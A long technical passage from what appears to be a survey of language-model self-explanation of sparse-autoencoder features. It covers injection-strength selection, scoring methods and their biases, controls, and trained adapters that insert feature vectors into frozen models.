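The threshold of 0.01 is questionable. Gemma 2B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a value of 0.01 could arise by chance in any single comparison. It would be safer to subtract the self-similarity measured with no injection, so that only the change counts.

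The second quantity is the entropy of the first token of the answer, which measures how undecided the model is:

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_t p_\alpha(t)\,\log p_\alpha(t).$$

Here $p_\alpha(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at strength $\alpha$. Entropy tends to grow at high strengths, so it can show where the definitions become generic, which self-similarity does not. It also often has a local minimum at a strength between about 30 and 50, which frequently coincides with the best explanation.

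However, one can't simply take the lowest value on the whole curve, because it is usually at a smaller strength, sometimes at zero. This makes sense, because a model can assign high probability to the first token of an answer that has nothing to do with the feature. Looking at only one token is another weakness. All three definitions of the event-handling feature begin with "a", so a high-probability first token would not have distinguished them.

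The post offers a theoretical argument for entropy, which its authors call highly speculative. If the model uses the feature, then the feature $f$ and the first token $t$ share information, and

$$I(t; f) = H(t) - H(t \mid f).$$

If $H(t)$ is fixed, lower entropy given the feature means more shared information. But the equation averages over many features. For a single feature, low entropy might only mean that the model is giving its default answer. The paper's preliminary experiments also gave the argument little support.

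Since self-similarity rises with strength and entropy rises when the answers deteriorate, the post combines the two. It normalises both and takes a weighted difference, which one can write as

$$C(\alpha) = w\,\hat S(\alpha) - (1-w)\,\hat H(\alpha),$$

where the hats mark normalised values and $w$ is a weight that the authors did not tune extensively. This composite put the best strength among its top three much more often than either quantity alone.

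In a test on features from layer 6, Llama 70B judged whether answers generated at 32 strengths agreed with the existing labels. Agreement was about 51% with all 32 answers and about 54% with only the composite's top three, so discarding the other 29 did not appear to reduce agreement. But the composite does discard some good explanations. In a manual check of 100 features where the judge had found disagreement, the right answer was present but outside the top three for 5 features, or 10 under a stricter reading. The rate may be lower among all features, since the check included only disagreements.

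The composite also can't detect shapes that a person might notice in the curves, such as a local minimum in the entropy or a bend in the self-similarity, because a weighted difference depends only on the values. One reader observed that the self-similarity curve often bends in the middle, roughly where the correct explanations are. The authors replied that the pattern is frequent, but that random spikes and early peaks in entropy sometimes disturb it. They suggest peak-finding algorithms as an improvement. Two other ideas didn't help. Comparing the first-token probabilities with those for an average word embedding gave results much like entropy. Exaggerating the difference that the injected vector made to the model's predictions made the answers worse when the exaggeration was large.

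### Trying several strengths for every feature

Later researchers mostly generate an answer at each of a few strengths and use a test to choose among them, rather than looking for a formula. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted each vector at 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 times its original length to get an untrained baseline for Llama 3.1 8B. They report the best of the five explanations and call the result an upper bound on the untrained method's performance. This is accurate because a user without a reference label couldn't know which of the five was best.

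Pepper and colleagues use a more systematic grid. They start with vectors of length one and multiply them by one of twelve strengths between 0.1 and 23.3, each about 1.6 times the one before. For every combination of method and dataset, they run a small calibration to find the best six consecutive strengths, then generate one candidate description per feature at each of the six. The highest of these strengths is about eleven times the lowest, so the range can suit features that need quite different strengths. They score the candidates, keep the best one and score it again with fresh random choices, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

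They also counted how many of the six strengths gave an accurate description of each feature. A description counted as accurate if at least one of ten texts written from it activated the feature, which is a low bar. Before they trained a small transformation of the injected vector, the count varied widely across features. After training, many more features had accurate descriptions at all six strengths. The result was the same on Gemma 2 9B.

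Without training, 51% of the features in Llama Scope, a public set for Llama 3.1 8B, got no description that activated them at any of the six strengths. With training, that fell to 31%. Better selection among the six can't help those features, so for a large share of an SAE, something besides the choice of strength is also an obstacle, and perhaps the main one.

The clearest measurements of performance at each strength come from a side experiment. Pepper and colleagues trained a version of their transformation on labels written entirely in capitals and tested it on 1,000 features. The table gives the share of generated texts that activated the feature and the share of descriptions in capitals.

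| Strength | Texts that activated the feature | Descriptions in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 28.3% | 99.9% |
| 1.3 | 40.7% | 99.4% |
| 2.1 | 42.8% | 80.1% |
| 3.4 | 38.5% | 16.8% |
| 5.5 | 24.6% | 1.4% |

The best single strength for all features reached 42.8%. Choosing the best of the six strengths for each feature raised the figure to 60.7%, even after the second round of scoring. Some of that gain comes from having six attempts, but it is still a strong reason not to use one strength for every feature.

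When the strength is too low or too high, the failures differ from those of an untrained model. The trained transformation adds a constant to every vector, and at low strength this constant dominates. The event-handling feature then produces a vague label in the trained style, about the assistant explaining a new concept, instead of a mound of earth. At 5.5 the vector overwhelms the constant, and the model answers that the word is a preposition. So with this kind of training, a generic answer is a sign that the strength is too low, which is the opposite of the 2024 rule.

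The best strength can also depend on what the description is for. Pepper and colleagues tested descriptions from their trained transformations for Llama 3.3 70B on how well they predicted which given texts activate a feature, and on how well they guided a model in writing new texts that activate it. For each of two transformations, they looked at the 20 features where the two tests disagreed most about the best description. In 17 of the 20 cases for each transformation, the description that was better for writing texts came from the higher strength. For one feature, strength 0.5 gave "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages" and strength 1.3 gave the narrower "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code". These are the most extreme cases, so the tendency is probably weaker for ordinary features.

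### Strength in a model trained to describe features

Fine-tuning the model itself appears to make the choice much easier. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B at six strengths of norm-matched addition and measured how often its descriptions agreed with existing labels. The cosines in the table come from the formula above, assuming the direction is perpendicular to the activation.

| Strength $a$ | Cosine with the direction | Agreement, 1,000 features of ordinary label quality | Agreement, 1,000 features with the strictest label filter |
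|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 52.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 52.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 52.7% | 53.4% |

Performance is almost the same at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Gaps of one or two points could easily be chance, since each test set has 1,000 features and each strength had only one training run. Performance collapses only at 0.01, where the injection rotates the activation by about half a degree.

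Meng and colleagues used the same strength for fine-tuning and inference in each row, so the table describes six separately trained models, each tested at the strength it was trained with. The table shows that a designer can choose from a wide range of training strengths, but not that a trained model accepts any strength. No row, for example, covers training at 0.2 and injecting at 1.0. Anyone who downloads a trained model should use the strength from its training, and test others before relying on them.

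The 18.9% at the weakest setting is surprisingly high, since the same model without fine-tuning reached only 1.6% at a strength twenty times greater. This suggests that a fine-tuned model can identify a direction even when it is injected very weakly. But some of the agreement may be guesswork, because fine-tuning also teaches the model what labels usually look like, and the judge accepted descriptions that were broader than the label or only closely associated with it. The published comparison doesn't include a run with the same training and no injected vector, which would show how much of the agreement comes from guessing.

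### A procedure for a new model

No published injection strength is safe to copy for an untrained model. The following procedure to choose a strength uses replacement and needs only a few hundred short generations before the main run.

1. Run some ordinary text through the model and record the length of the residual stream at the layer where you plan to insert the vector. Leave out the first token, which in many models is far longer than the rest. Call the typical length $r$. If you insert at the embedding layer, check whether the model multiplies its embeddings by a constant, and measure the length after that step.
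2. Test the set-up with a real word. Take the embedding of "phone", insert it at the embedding layer at its natural length and ask the question. This is equivalent to typing the word, so if the model doesn't define a phone, there is a mistake in the code or the prompt.
3. Choose about ten features whose meaning is obvious from their top texts, including a few that don't correspond to a single word. Add two or three random directions as controls.
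4. Scale every direction to length one and generate answers at twelve strengths, starting at $r/10$ and multiplying by 1.6 each time. This reaches about $18r$. If the best answers are at either end, extend the grid in that direction.
5. Find the six consecutive strengths that give a correct definition for the most test features, and use those six for everything else. Repeat the calibration if you change the layer, the wording of the question or the source of the vectors. A window chosen for SAE features may not suit steering vectors.
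6. For each new feature, generate an answer at all six strengths and look for a description that recurs at neighbouring ones. Recurrence is weak evidence if the description is generic, and no evidence at all if the random directions produce it too.
7. If there are too many features to read, compute self-similarity and first-token entropy as well. Subtract the self-similarity without injection, set aside features for which it hardly changes, and use the composite to reduce the rest to three candidates each.
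8. Test the remaining candidates against the feature's actual activations, and use different texts for choosing the winner and for reporting its score.

If no candidate passes, one finer grid around the most promising strength is worth trying. If that also fails, the feature is best recorded as unexplained, because some directions, such as those for spelling patterns, can fail at every strength.

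## Scoring an explanation

Researchers check a description of a feature against an existing label, the texts that activate the feature, or what the model writes when they amplify the feature. The same description can score well on one check and poorly on another, and any of these scores means little unless researchers also know what a meaningless description would have scored.

### Agreement with an existing label

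The simplest way to score an explanation is to have a judge model rate how similar it is to the feature's existing label. Li and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and convert its ratings on a five-point scale to scores from 0 to 1. They instruct the judge to give the top rating when it is unsure between the top two, which biases the scores slightly upward.

The judge seems adequate. A human annotator judged which description in each of 100 pairs better matched its label. The judge gave the same answer in 64 cases and the opposite answer in only 3. In most of the other 33, either the judge or the annotator called a tie.

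The labels are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions from their fine-tuned model that the judge had scored at zero. They attributed about 43% of the zeros to poor labels, 27% to real mistakes by the model, 18% to features that are almost never active, and 11% to the judge. One of the features is active on phrases like "rather than". The model correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label was about computational processes. A model without the fine-tuning makes more real mistakes, so bad labels probably explain a smaller share of its zeros.

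Agreement with example-based labels can't show that self-explanation is better than those labels, because the existing label gets a perfect score by definition and any correction to it counts as an error. For example, the event-handling feature's existing label is "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features share. Pepper and colleagues found that only 2% of texts written from this label activated the feature. A judge scoring agreement would give full marks to a copy of the label and a low mark to a correct description.

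### Detection scoring

In detection scoring, the judge reads the description and a set of texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. Precision $P$ is the share of accepted texts that really do activate it. Recall $R$ is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts. The usual summary is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A useless description can get a fairly high $F_1$. If half the texts activate the feature and the description is so vague that the judge accepts everything, then $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.67$. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instead uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. A judge that accepts everything then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

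The choice of non-activating texts also affects the score. If they are random web pages, "cooking" will look like a good description of a feature that is active only on the word "simmer". He and colleagues used a harder test, in which human annotators had to choose between an activating text and a text with a similar meaning on which the feature was inactive.

A variant called fuzzing tests whether the description picks out the right words. Paulo and colleagues mark some tokens in each text and ask the judge whether every marked token fits the description. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, marking "tight end" is correct, but marking "about" in a sentence on football coaches is wrong.

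Detection scoring also needs recorded activations. Pepper and colleagues report no detection scores for one of their SAEs because nobody had published a suitable set of texts. For another SAE, their judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that may misapply a good description.

### Generation scoring

In generation scoring, a model writes new texts from the description, so no recorded texts are needed. Pepper and colleagues ask for very short conversations and count a conversation as a hit if the feature activates above zero anywhere in it. They ignore the first token because some SAEs give spurious activations there. The hit rate is the share of texts that are hits, and coverage is the share of features with at least one hit.

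The weakness of this rule is that the faintest activation counts as a hit. If a feature is active in a third of all short conversations, even a wrong description of it will get a hit rate of about a third. The conversation format can also produce hits regardless of the description, for example when the feature responds to an assistant's polite opening.

He et al. use a stricter rule, counting a text only if it activates the feature at more than half of the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. But that maximum comes from a limited sample of texts. For a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, the recorded maximum was about 3, but one generated text reached 12.4, about eight times the threshold.

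The input score of Gur-Arieh et al. adds a comparison between five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, all written by a model. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. This accounts for features that are active everywhere, but a description can pass by a tiny margin. One faint activation in the first group is enough if the second has none. He et al. also report the gap between the two averages in raw activation units. These units differ greatly between SAEs, so one can compare gaps only within a single SAE.

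A description with a high hit rate may not be useful to a reader. In one case from Pepper and colleagues, the fragment "My existence or presence is" had a hit rate of 100%.

### Broad and narrow labels

Detection and generation can favour different labels for the same feature. Suppose a feature is strongly active on violins and weakly active on some other orchestral music. A hypothetical detection set has ten texts that activate the feature, four of them about violins, and ten that don't.

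| | "Classical music" | "Violins" |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Other texts accepted | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Detection $F_1$ | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Generated texts that activate the feature | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 90% |

The broad label scores higher on detection because it includes the weaker cases, but lower on generation because a model asked to write about classical music will often write about pianists or opera. The narrow label gets the model to write about violins but misses six of the activating texts. Coverage doesn't distinguish the labels, since both get at least one hit.

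The choice of summary statistic also matters. If all ten non-activating texts were about piano music and opera, the judge would accept all twenty texts under the broad label. The broad label's $F_1$ would fall to 0.67, still above the narrow label's 0.57, but its AUC would be 0.5, below the narrow label's 0.7.

Pepper and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In one of the most extreme disagreements among 1,000 features, for a feature in Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" had an $F_1$ of 0.86 and a hit rate of zero, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" had an $F_1$ of zero and a hit rate of 100%. Pepper and colleagues suggest that a feature has a core of concepts that activate it reliably and a periphery of related concepts that activate it less often.

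They also choose the best description separately for each score. A method can therefore get good detection and generation results from different descriptions of the same feature, even if no single description does well on both.

### Simulation

Simulation asks for more detail than detection. A model reads the description and a text, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged over texts:

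$$\mathrm{score}(E) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(a(x,t),\ \hat a(x,t,E)\big)\big].$$

Here $E$ is the description, $a(x,t)$ is the real activation on token $t$ of text $x$, and $\hat a$ is the prediction. Li and colleagues define $a$ as the dot product of the residual stream with the direction, so the score also works for steering vectors.

Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicts every activation at half its real size still gets a correlation of 1. But correlation is very sensitive to position. If a feature is active on one token in a text of twenty, a simulator that predicts the activation one token too late gets a correlation of −0.05, no better than a simulator with no useful description. Features for punctuation or for the second word of a phrase can easily score badly for this reason.

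A low score may also result from the simulator's errors. Neuronpedia's own labels scored only 43.3 out of 100 in tests by Li and colleagues, which could reflect bad labels, bad predictions or both. They trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may work better with descriptions in that style than with the dictionary definitions an untrained model gives.

### The output score

The output score of Gur-Arieh and colleagues tests what the decoder direction does to the model's text:

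1. Give the model open-ended openings such as "I think" and let it continue while the feature is amplified. They use three openings and four strengths, which makes 12 texts.
2. Do the same for two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a judge the description and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches.

The strengths are chosen so that each feature changes the model's next-token probabilities by a comparable amount. Otherwise the judge might compare one strongly altered set with two that hardly changed.

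Guessing gives a score of 33%. If the judge recognises the right set for a share $k$ of features and guesses on the rest, the score is $k + (1-k)/3$, so a score of 50% means that the judge recognises the right set for only 25% of features. The test is also easy to pass with a broad description, because two random features are unlikely to share a topic with the right one. For example, "technology" is enough to tell a programming feature from one about cooking and one about the Bible.

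For the feature that is active on business competition and promotes "war", the description "war" should do well on the output score and badly on detection, while "business competition" should do the reverse. It therefore makes sense to report at least one score for what activates a feature and at least one for what it promotes.

Training a model to do better on one score can lower the other. He et al. train their model to prefer descriptions whose generated texts activate the feature strongly. When they let it choose from 10 candidates per feature instead of 2, the hit rate rose but the output score fell. They suggest that picking the description with the highest activation makes it too narrow to cover the feature's wider meaning. This was a single comparison on one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

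### Choosing the best of six

Generating descriptions at six injection strengths and reporting the best score biases the reported score upward. Suppose all six descriptions are identical, with a true hit rate of 50%, and each is scored from ten generated texts. The highest of the six scores will average about 70%, with the extra 20 points due to chance.

Pepper and colleagues remove this bias with a second round of scoring. They pick the winning description with one random seed and report only its score under a new seed, so the reported average in the example above would return to 50%. For detection, a new seed alone may not be enough, because a description can win by fitting the particular texts in the first set.

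Having six different candidates gives a method a real advantage, which rescoring doesn't remove. A fair comparison gives the other method six candidates too. Pepper and colleagues do this for existing labels by adding five paraphrases of each. On Llama 3.3 70B, the hit rate was 60% with the paraphrases and 50% with six copies of the same label. These results still measure a method that includes a scorer, so someone who reads a single answer, or picks one by eye, should expect lower quality.

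They don't rescore coverage, because they consider it much less sensitive to this bias. That is doubtful for descriptions that rarely get a hit. If each text has a 2% chance of activating the feature by accident, ten texts have an 18% chance of producing at least one hit. For six descriptions with ten texts each, the chance is 70%. Coverage is therefore informative only when compared with a control that had the same number of attempts.

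### Controls

Each control below produces a description without using the direction under study. The researcher then scores that description on the original feature, with the same number of candidates and the same selection procedure.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A random direction of equal norm | Any injection of that size leads to a description that scores well |
| Another feature's direction | Any typical feature description would score as well on this feature |
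| A zero vector | The question, or something learned in training, produces the answer without the direction |
| The label of the nearest training feature | A trained model only finds a similar feature and repeats its label |

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, ran the first two controls on 1,000 features from the part of Gemma 3 that processes images. They showed the model a blank white image, added a feature's direction and asked what the model saw. They then used an image generator to make pictures from each answer and measured the feature's activation on those pictures. The activation averaged 0.353 for real directions and 0.008 for each control, so the answers depended on the specific direction.

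Ferrando and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, to compare each description with the images that activate the feature most. Descriptions of real directions scored 0.186, and descriptions of the same random controls scored 0.179. Even explanations based on example images reached only 0.190. The score hardly separates real directions from random ones, which nobody could tell from 0.186 without the control.

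Another feature's direction is usually the harder control, because it tends to produce a specific description in the right style. He et al. use a related test that needs no texts. They take the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder directions are least similar and count how many have descriptions among the 10% most similar. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, about 10% would. For Neuronpedia's default labels, 16% did, which suggests that many labels are too generic. However, the least similar directions may include near-opposites, and two opposite features can reasonably have similar descriptions.

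Injecting a zero vector shows what the model outputs when there is nothing to describe. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the blank image with no feature added, the 4B and 12B versions described a white space, but the 27B version described a bird in flight. Pepper and colleagues gave a zero vector to one of their trained transformations and got "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". That would fit many conversations, so it could match some examples of unrelated features. When the injected vector replaces the placeholder's activation, a zero vector also erases the placeholder, so it is worth also asking the question with no injection.

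The last control applies only to trained methods. Li and colleagues find the training feature $v_i$ with the largest dot product with the new direction $v$ and copy its label. A trained model has to beat this control to show that it does more than look up similar features. The copied labels agreed with existing labels better than the untrained model's best descriptions did (58.5 to 40.1 out of 100), but scored slightly worse on simulation (33.7 to 36.4). Part of their advantage on agreement may come from being written like labels.

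## Keeping the model frozen and learning how to insert the vector

Pepper and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small function that transforms the vector before the model receives it. With this function, Llama 3.1 8B no longer gave three conflicting definitions of the event-handling feature. At the same three strengths, it produced "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" and two close variants, and 98 to 100% of the texts written from these descriptions activated the feature.

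The function, called an adapter, takes a direction $h$ of length one and returns a vector $f(h)$, which replaces the placeholder's embedding. The model is kept frozen because fine-tuning would change the model being studied, so its description of a feature may partly reflect the fine-tuning. With an adapter, the question is answered by the same model that the feature came from.

### How the training works

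The training data are pairs of a vector and a label. For SAE features, the labels are existing example-based explanations. Each training step has four parts:

1. Apply $f$ to the direction and insert the result at the placeholder.
2. Give the model the question, the start of the answer and the existing label, followed by a closing quotation mark and the marker that ends a turn.
3. Measure how much probability the model assigned to each token of the label.
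4. Trace the error back through the frozen layers to the adapter, and adjust only the adapter.

The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t \mid \text{question},\, f(h),\, y_{<t}\big).$$

The closing quotation mark in the training labels is what gets the model to write one description and stop.

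During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier part of the label, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) criticises this kind of training because it gives little feedback on the quality of a complete description. The average loss also weights all tokens equally. In a label such as "references to specific locations", the first two words are stock phrasing and only the last carries much information about the feature. An adapter can lower its loss a good deal by making the stock phrasing more probable.

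### From one learned number to 16.8 million

Pepper and colleagues compared adapters of very different sizes on Llama Scope features from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has width $d = 4{,}096$. The table gives the loss on features held out from training. The last column converts each loss $\mathcal{L}$ to $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, the typical probability of the correct next token.

| Form | $f(h)$ | Learned numbers | Validation loss | Typical probability |
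|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $h$ | 0 | 4.834 | 0.8% |
| Scale only | $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 | 1.1% |
| Scale and bias | $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 | 16.7% |
| Scale, bias and rank 4 | $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$ | 37,000 | 1.694 | 18.4% |
| Scale, bias and rank 64 | as above | 528,000 | 1.619 | 19.8% |
| Rank 4 and bias, no scaled copy | $UV^\top h + b$ | 37,000 | 2.002 | 13.5% |
| Rank 64 and bias, no scaled copy | as above | 528,000 | 1.646 | 19.3% |
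| Full matrix and bias | $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 17.5% |

The adapter adds the same bias vector $b$ to every direction. $U$ and $V$ are matrices with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. The product $V^\top h$ reduces the direction to $r$ numbers, and $U$ turns them back into a full-width vector. A rank of 256 did no better than 64.

The scaled copy $\alpha h$ matters most when the rank is low. Without it, a rank-4 adapter passes on only four numbers about each feature and discards the rest of the direction. Adding the copy lowers the loss by 0.31, while raising the rank from 4 to 64 with the copy in place lowers it by 0.075.

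Learning only a scale achieved little, which fits the earlier derivation, where normalisation cancels the length of an inserted vector at the first attention step. With a bias, the input to that step is $\mathrm{norm}(\alpha h + b)$, so the scale sets the proportion of feature to bias from the start.

### What the bias contributes

Pepper and colleagues attribute about 85% of the improvement to the bias. The calculation divides the drop in loss from adding the bias by the drop from the identity to the best adapter:

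$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} = \frac{2.756}{3.215} \approx 0.857.$$

The percentage depends on the data. The same calculation gives 80% for topic vectors, which represent the subjects of Wikipedia articles. For features of Gemma 2 9B, it gives 96% with a dictionary of 131,000 features and almost 100% with one of 16,000.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 85% of the ability to read a feature lies in one constant vector. The bias is the same for every feature, so it can't say anything about the difference between two of them. For any directions $h_1$ and $h_2$,

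$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha\,(h_1 - h_2).$$

Any difference between the two descriptions must come from the directions themselves and from how the frozen model processes them. The bias can make the model better at putting the information in a direction into words, but it can also make typical labels more probable whether or not they fit.

An adapter that outputs only $b$ and ignores the feature would separate these effects, but Pepper and colleagues report no such run. The closest comparison is the rank-4 adapter without the scaled copy, which achieves 88% of the best adapter's improvement in loss using just four numbers about each feature. This isn't a true control, because four numbers could still distinguish code from prose or names from verbs, but it suggests that most of the improvement requires very little information from the vector.

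Injecting a zero vector shows what the bias produces alone, since $f(0) = b$. With this input, an adapter trained on Llama Scope labels produces "references to specific locations and their characteristics", which has the form of a typical feature label. One trained on topic vectors produces "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and when Pepper and colleagues sampled more answers from it, many concerned Russian culture. A similar adapter for Qwen 2.5 7B tends to produce answers about music. So the bias supplies a default answer as well as a format, and that answer can be quite specific. Before using an adapter, it is worth collecting a few dozen answers to the zero vector, because any later description that resembles them is suspect.

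The earlier experiment with labels in capitals separates format from content more clearly. At the weakest strength, where the bias dominates, the format was perfect but the hit rate was less than a third of its peak, so most of the accuracy at the best strength came from the direction. The unusual format also did little harm. With the best of six candidates per feature, the adapter trained on capitals reached 60.7%, compared with 61.8% for one trained on the ordinary labels. Of the winning descriptions from the adapter trained on capitals, 58% were in capitals.

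Results on Gemma 2 9B are the clearest warning against choosing an adapter by its loss. Pepper and colleagues tested three forms on 1,000 held-out features:

| Form | Validation loss | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and bias | 2.008 | 38.9% |
| Full matrix and bias | 1.986 | 37.0% |
| Scale, bias and rank 64 | 1.879 | 32.8% |

The order is exactly reversed, although the gap between the first two rows is within the margin of error. The third row is clearly worse than the first. Untrained self-explanation scored 28.5%, so reducing the loss by about 3.5 improved the score by roughly 10 points at most. The order isn't always reversed. On Llama 3.3 70B, the untrained method scored 48.1%, the scale and bias adapter 66.8%, and an adapter with a low-rank part 69.7%. Detection scoring ranked the scale and bias adapter above the low-rank one, at 0.760 to 0.747.

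These gains show that the bias improves more than the style of the loss calculation, but they don't show how. A phrase about callback functions is easier to turn into an example text than a dictionary definition is, so some of the higher score may come from better wording of information the untrained model had already extracted.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) includes the kind of control that is missing here, for a larger system that describes hidden states. The paper trains an adapter and fine-tunes the model that reads the adapter's output. When the adapter's output was removed, the fine-tuned model had no access to the hidden state, but it still did much better than the original model on classification questions. It remained weak on specific facts and summaries. Training can therefore teach a model to do well on questions with predictable answers, so a fair test needs questions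 whose answers the model can't guess.

### Why a full matrix memorises features

On Llama Scope, the full matrix reached a loss of 0.64 on its training features and 1.743 on the others, which correspond to typical probabilities of 53% and 17.5%. Pepper and colleagues call the overfitting catastrophic. That describes the gap between the two losses better than the result on the other features, which was still slightly better than the 1.787 reached with a scale and bias. The improvement was only 0.044, though, despite the matrix's 16.8 million learned numbers. Stopping after one pass through the data would have lowered its loss to 1.691, but an adapter with a low-rank part was already at 1.661 by then and kept improving until the third pass.

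The result was different for topic vectors, which Pepper and colleagues made by prompting the model with "Tell me about" and the name of a subject, recording the activation and subtracting the average over all subjects. The full matrix had the lowest loss of any form on these vectors, 1.160, compared with 1.366 for the scale and bias.

They explain the contrast by the number of dimensions that each set of vectors occupies. SAE decoder directions spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions. More than 90% of the variance among topic vectors lies in about 200. A matrix acts on a vector only along the dimensions that the vector uses, so for topic vectors most of $W$ hardly matters. The part that does has about

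$$4{,}096 \times 200 \approx 820{,}000$$

numbers, a twentieth of the whole. With about 50,000 labelled topics, that is 17 adjustable numbers per topic. For an SAE dictionary of about 45,000 labelled features, all 16.8 million are in play, or roughly 370 per feature.

With that much freedom, training can adjust the output for one feature while barely affecting the rest. If there were no more than 4,096 features and none was a combination of the others, a matrix could map each one to any output, like a lookup table. With tens of thousands of features, it can't do this perfectly, but it can still memorise a lot, and what it memorises about one feature is little help with a new one. A new topic vector, by contrast, is mostly a mixture of the same 200 directions as the topics the adapter was trained on. The scale and bias can't memorise in this way on either dataset, because any change to them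 alters the output for every feature.

The topic vectors also had about 17 labels each, whereas the features had one, so Pepper and colleagues tested whether this caused the difference. When they trained a full matrix on topics with one label each, the validation loss kept falling. When they gave each SAE feature five additional paraphrases of its label, the validation loss reached its minimum about a third of the way through the first pass, then rose. The number of labels therefore doesn't account for the difference.

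Poor labels are another possible cause that the tests don't address. Labels for SAE features are often wrong or too vague, while nearly all the topic labels are correct. Wrong labels contain nothing general to learn, so a flexible adapter can lower its training loss on them only by memorising. Paraphrasing a wrong label five times doesn't correct it. Training a full matrix on topic vectors with some labels scrambled would show how much label errors matter.

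The best adapter size also depends on the amount of data. With the 16,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, every addition to the scale and bias raised the validation loss, from 1.960 with the scale and bias alone to 2.156 at rank 256 and 2.327 for the full matrix. With the 131,000-feature dictionary, rank 64 gave the lowest loss, though not the best descriptions. The scale and bias are therefore the sensible first choice for SAE features, and a larger adapter is justified only if it improves the generated texts.

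### Transfer to other datasets and models

An adapter that has learned a general way to interpret directions should also work on directions from a different source. Pepper and colleagues trained adapters on topic vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on features from two sets of SAEs for the same model, Llama Scope and one from the company Goodfire. With the scale and bias, 41.1% of the generated texts activated the features for Llama Scope and 49.7% did for Goodfire. With the full matrix, which had worked better on topics, the rates were 23.4% and 34.7%.

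Adapters trained on Goodfire's labels scored highest on both sets of SAEs, even on Llama Scope, where other adapters were trained on matching data. Pepper and colleagues suggest that Goodfire's labels are better or that they suit a chat model. Llama Scope's SAEs come from the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

They also state that the advantage of simple adapters in transfer holds for Gemma 2 9B, but their figures support this in only one direction. Adapters trained on SAE features and tested on topics followed the pattern, though their scores were very low. When adapters were trained on topics and tested on SAE features, the scale and bias scored 17.1%, the full matrix 16.5% and the adapter with a low-rank part 26.1%. All three were below the untrained method's 28.5%, so an adapter trained on one kind of vector can do worse on another kind than no adapter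 at all.

An adapter works only with the model it was trained on. According to the model card *SelfIE Adapters for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, that adapter will produce garbage on any other model, even one with a residual stream of the same width. The vectors also need the same preparation as in training. Because the adapter was trained on activations with their layer's average subtracted, the card supplies the averages for layers 20 to 59, 40 in all, so that users can do the same. The training recipe does carry over to other model families. Separately trained adapters improved on the untrained method in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, although on Qwen 2.5 7B the scale-and-bias adapter did far worse on topics than the larger adapters.

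Reading one model's features with another model requires a map between their activation spaces. Meng and colleagues learned one without any labels. They ran the same text through two Gemma 3 models and fitted an affine map $A(x) = Wx + b$ that predicts the second model's activation from the first's. They then applied it to a feature's direction $v$ by taking the change that $v$ makes to the output:

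$$A(x + v) - A(x) = Wv.$$

This adapter only has to translate a direction, so its bias cancels and only its matrix matters. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B can already phrase the answer. With this map, the 27B model's descriptions of features from the 1B model agreed with existing labels in 18.2% of cases, about the same as the 17.6% from a fine-tuned 1B model. For features from the 4B model, agreement was 32.8% with the map and 37.6% with a fine-tuned 4B model.

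Two SAEs trained on the same layer need no map between them because their directions lie in the same space. The 27B model was fine-tuned only on a dictionary of 262,000 features, but its agreement was higher on a dictionary of 65,000 (64.4%) than on the larger one (52.3%). The smaller dictionary may have features or labels that are easier to match.

### Cost and the comparison with LoRA

Pepper and colleagues needed 4 to 6 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train an adapter for a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For a model with 70 to 72 billion, they needed 9 to 15 hours on three A100s, or 27 to 45 processor-hours. That is several times the roughly 10 they give when recommending the method to large laboratories, but it is still little compute. Their evaluations took about 136 processor-hours in total, more than they estimate for all the training.

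SAE features usually have a large public set of labels. In a test on Goodfire's features for Llama 3.1 8B, the scale and bias kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. The curve had the same shape on Llama Scope features, which the adapter had not trained on.

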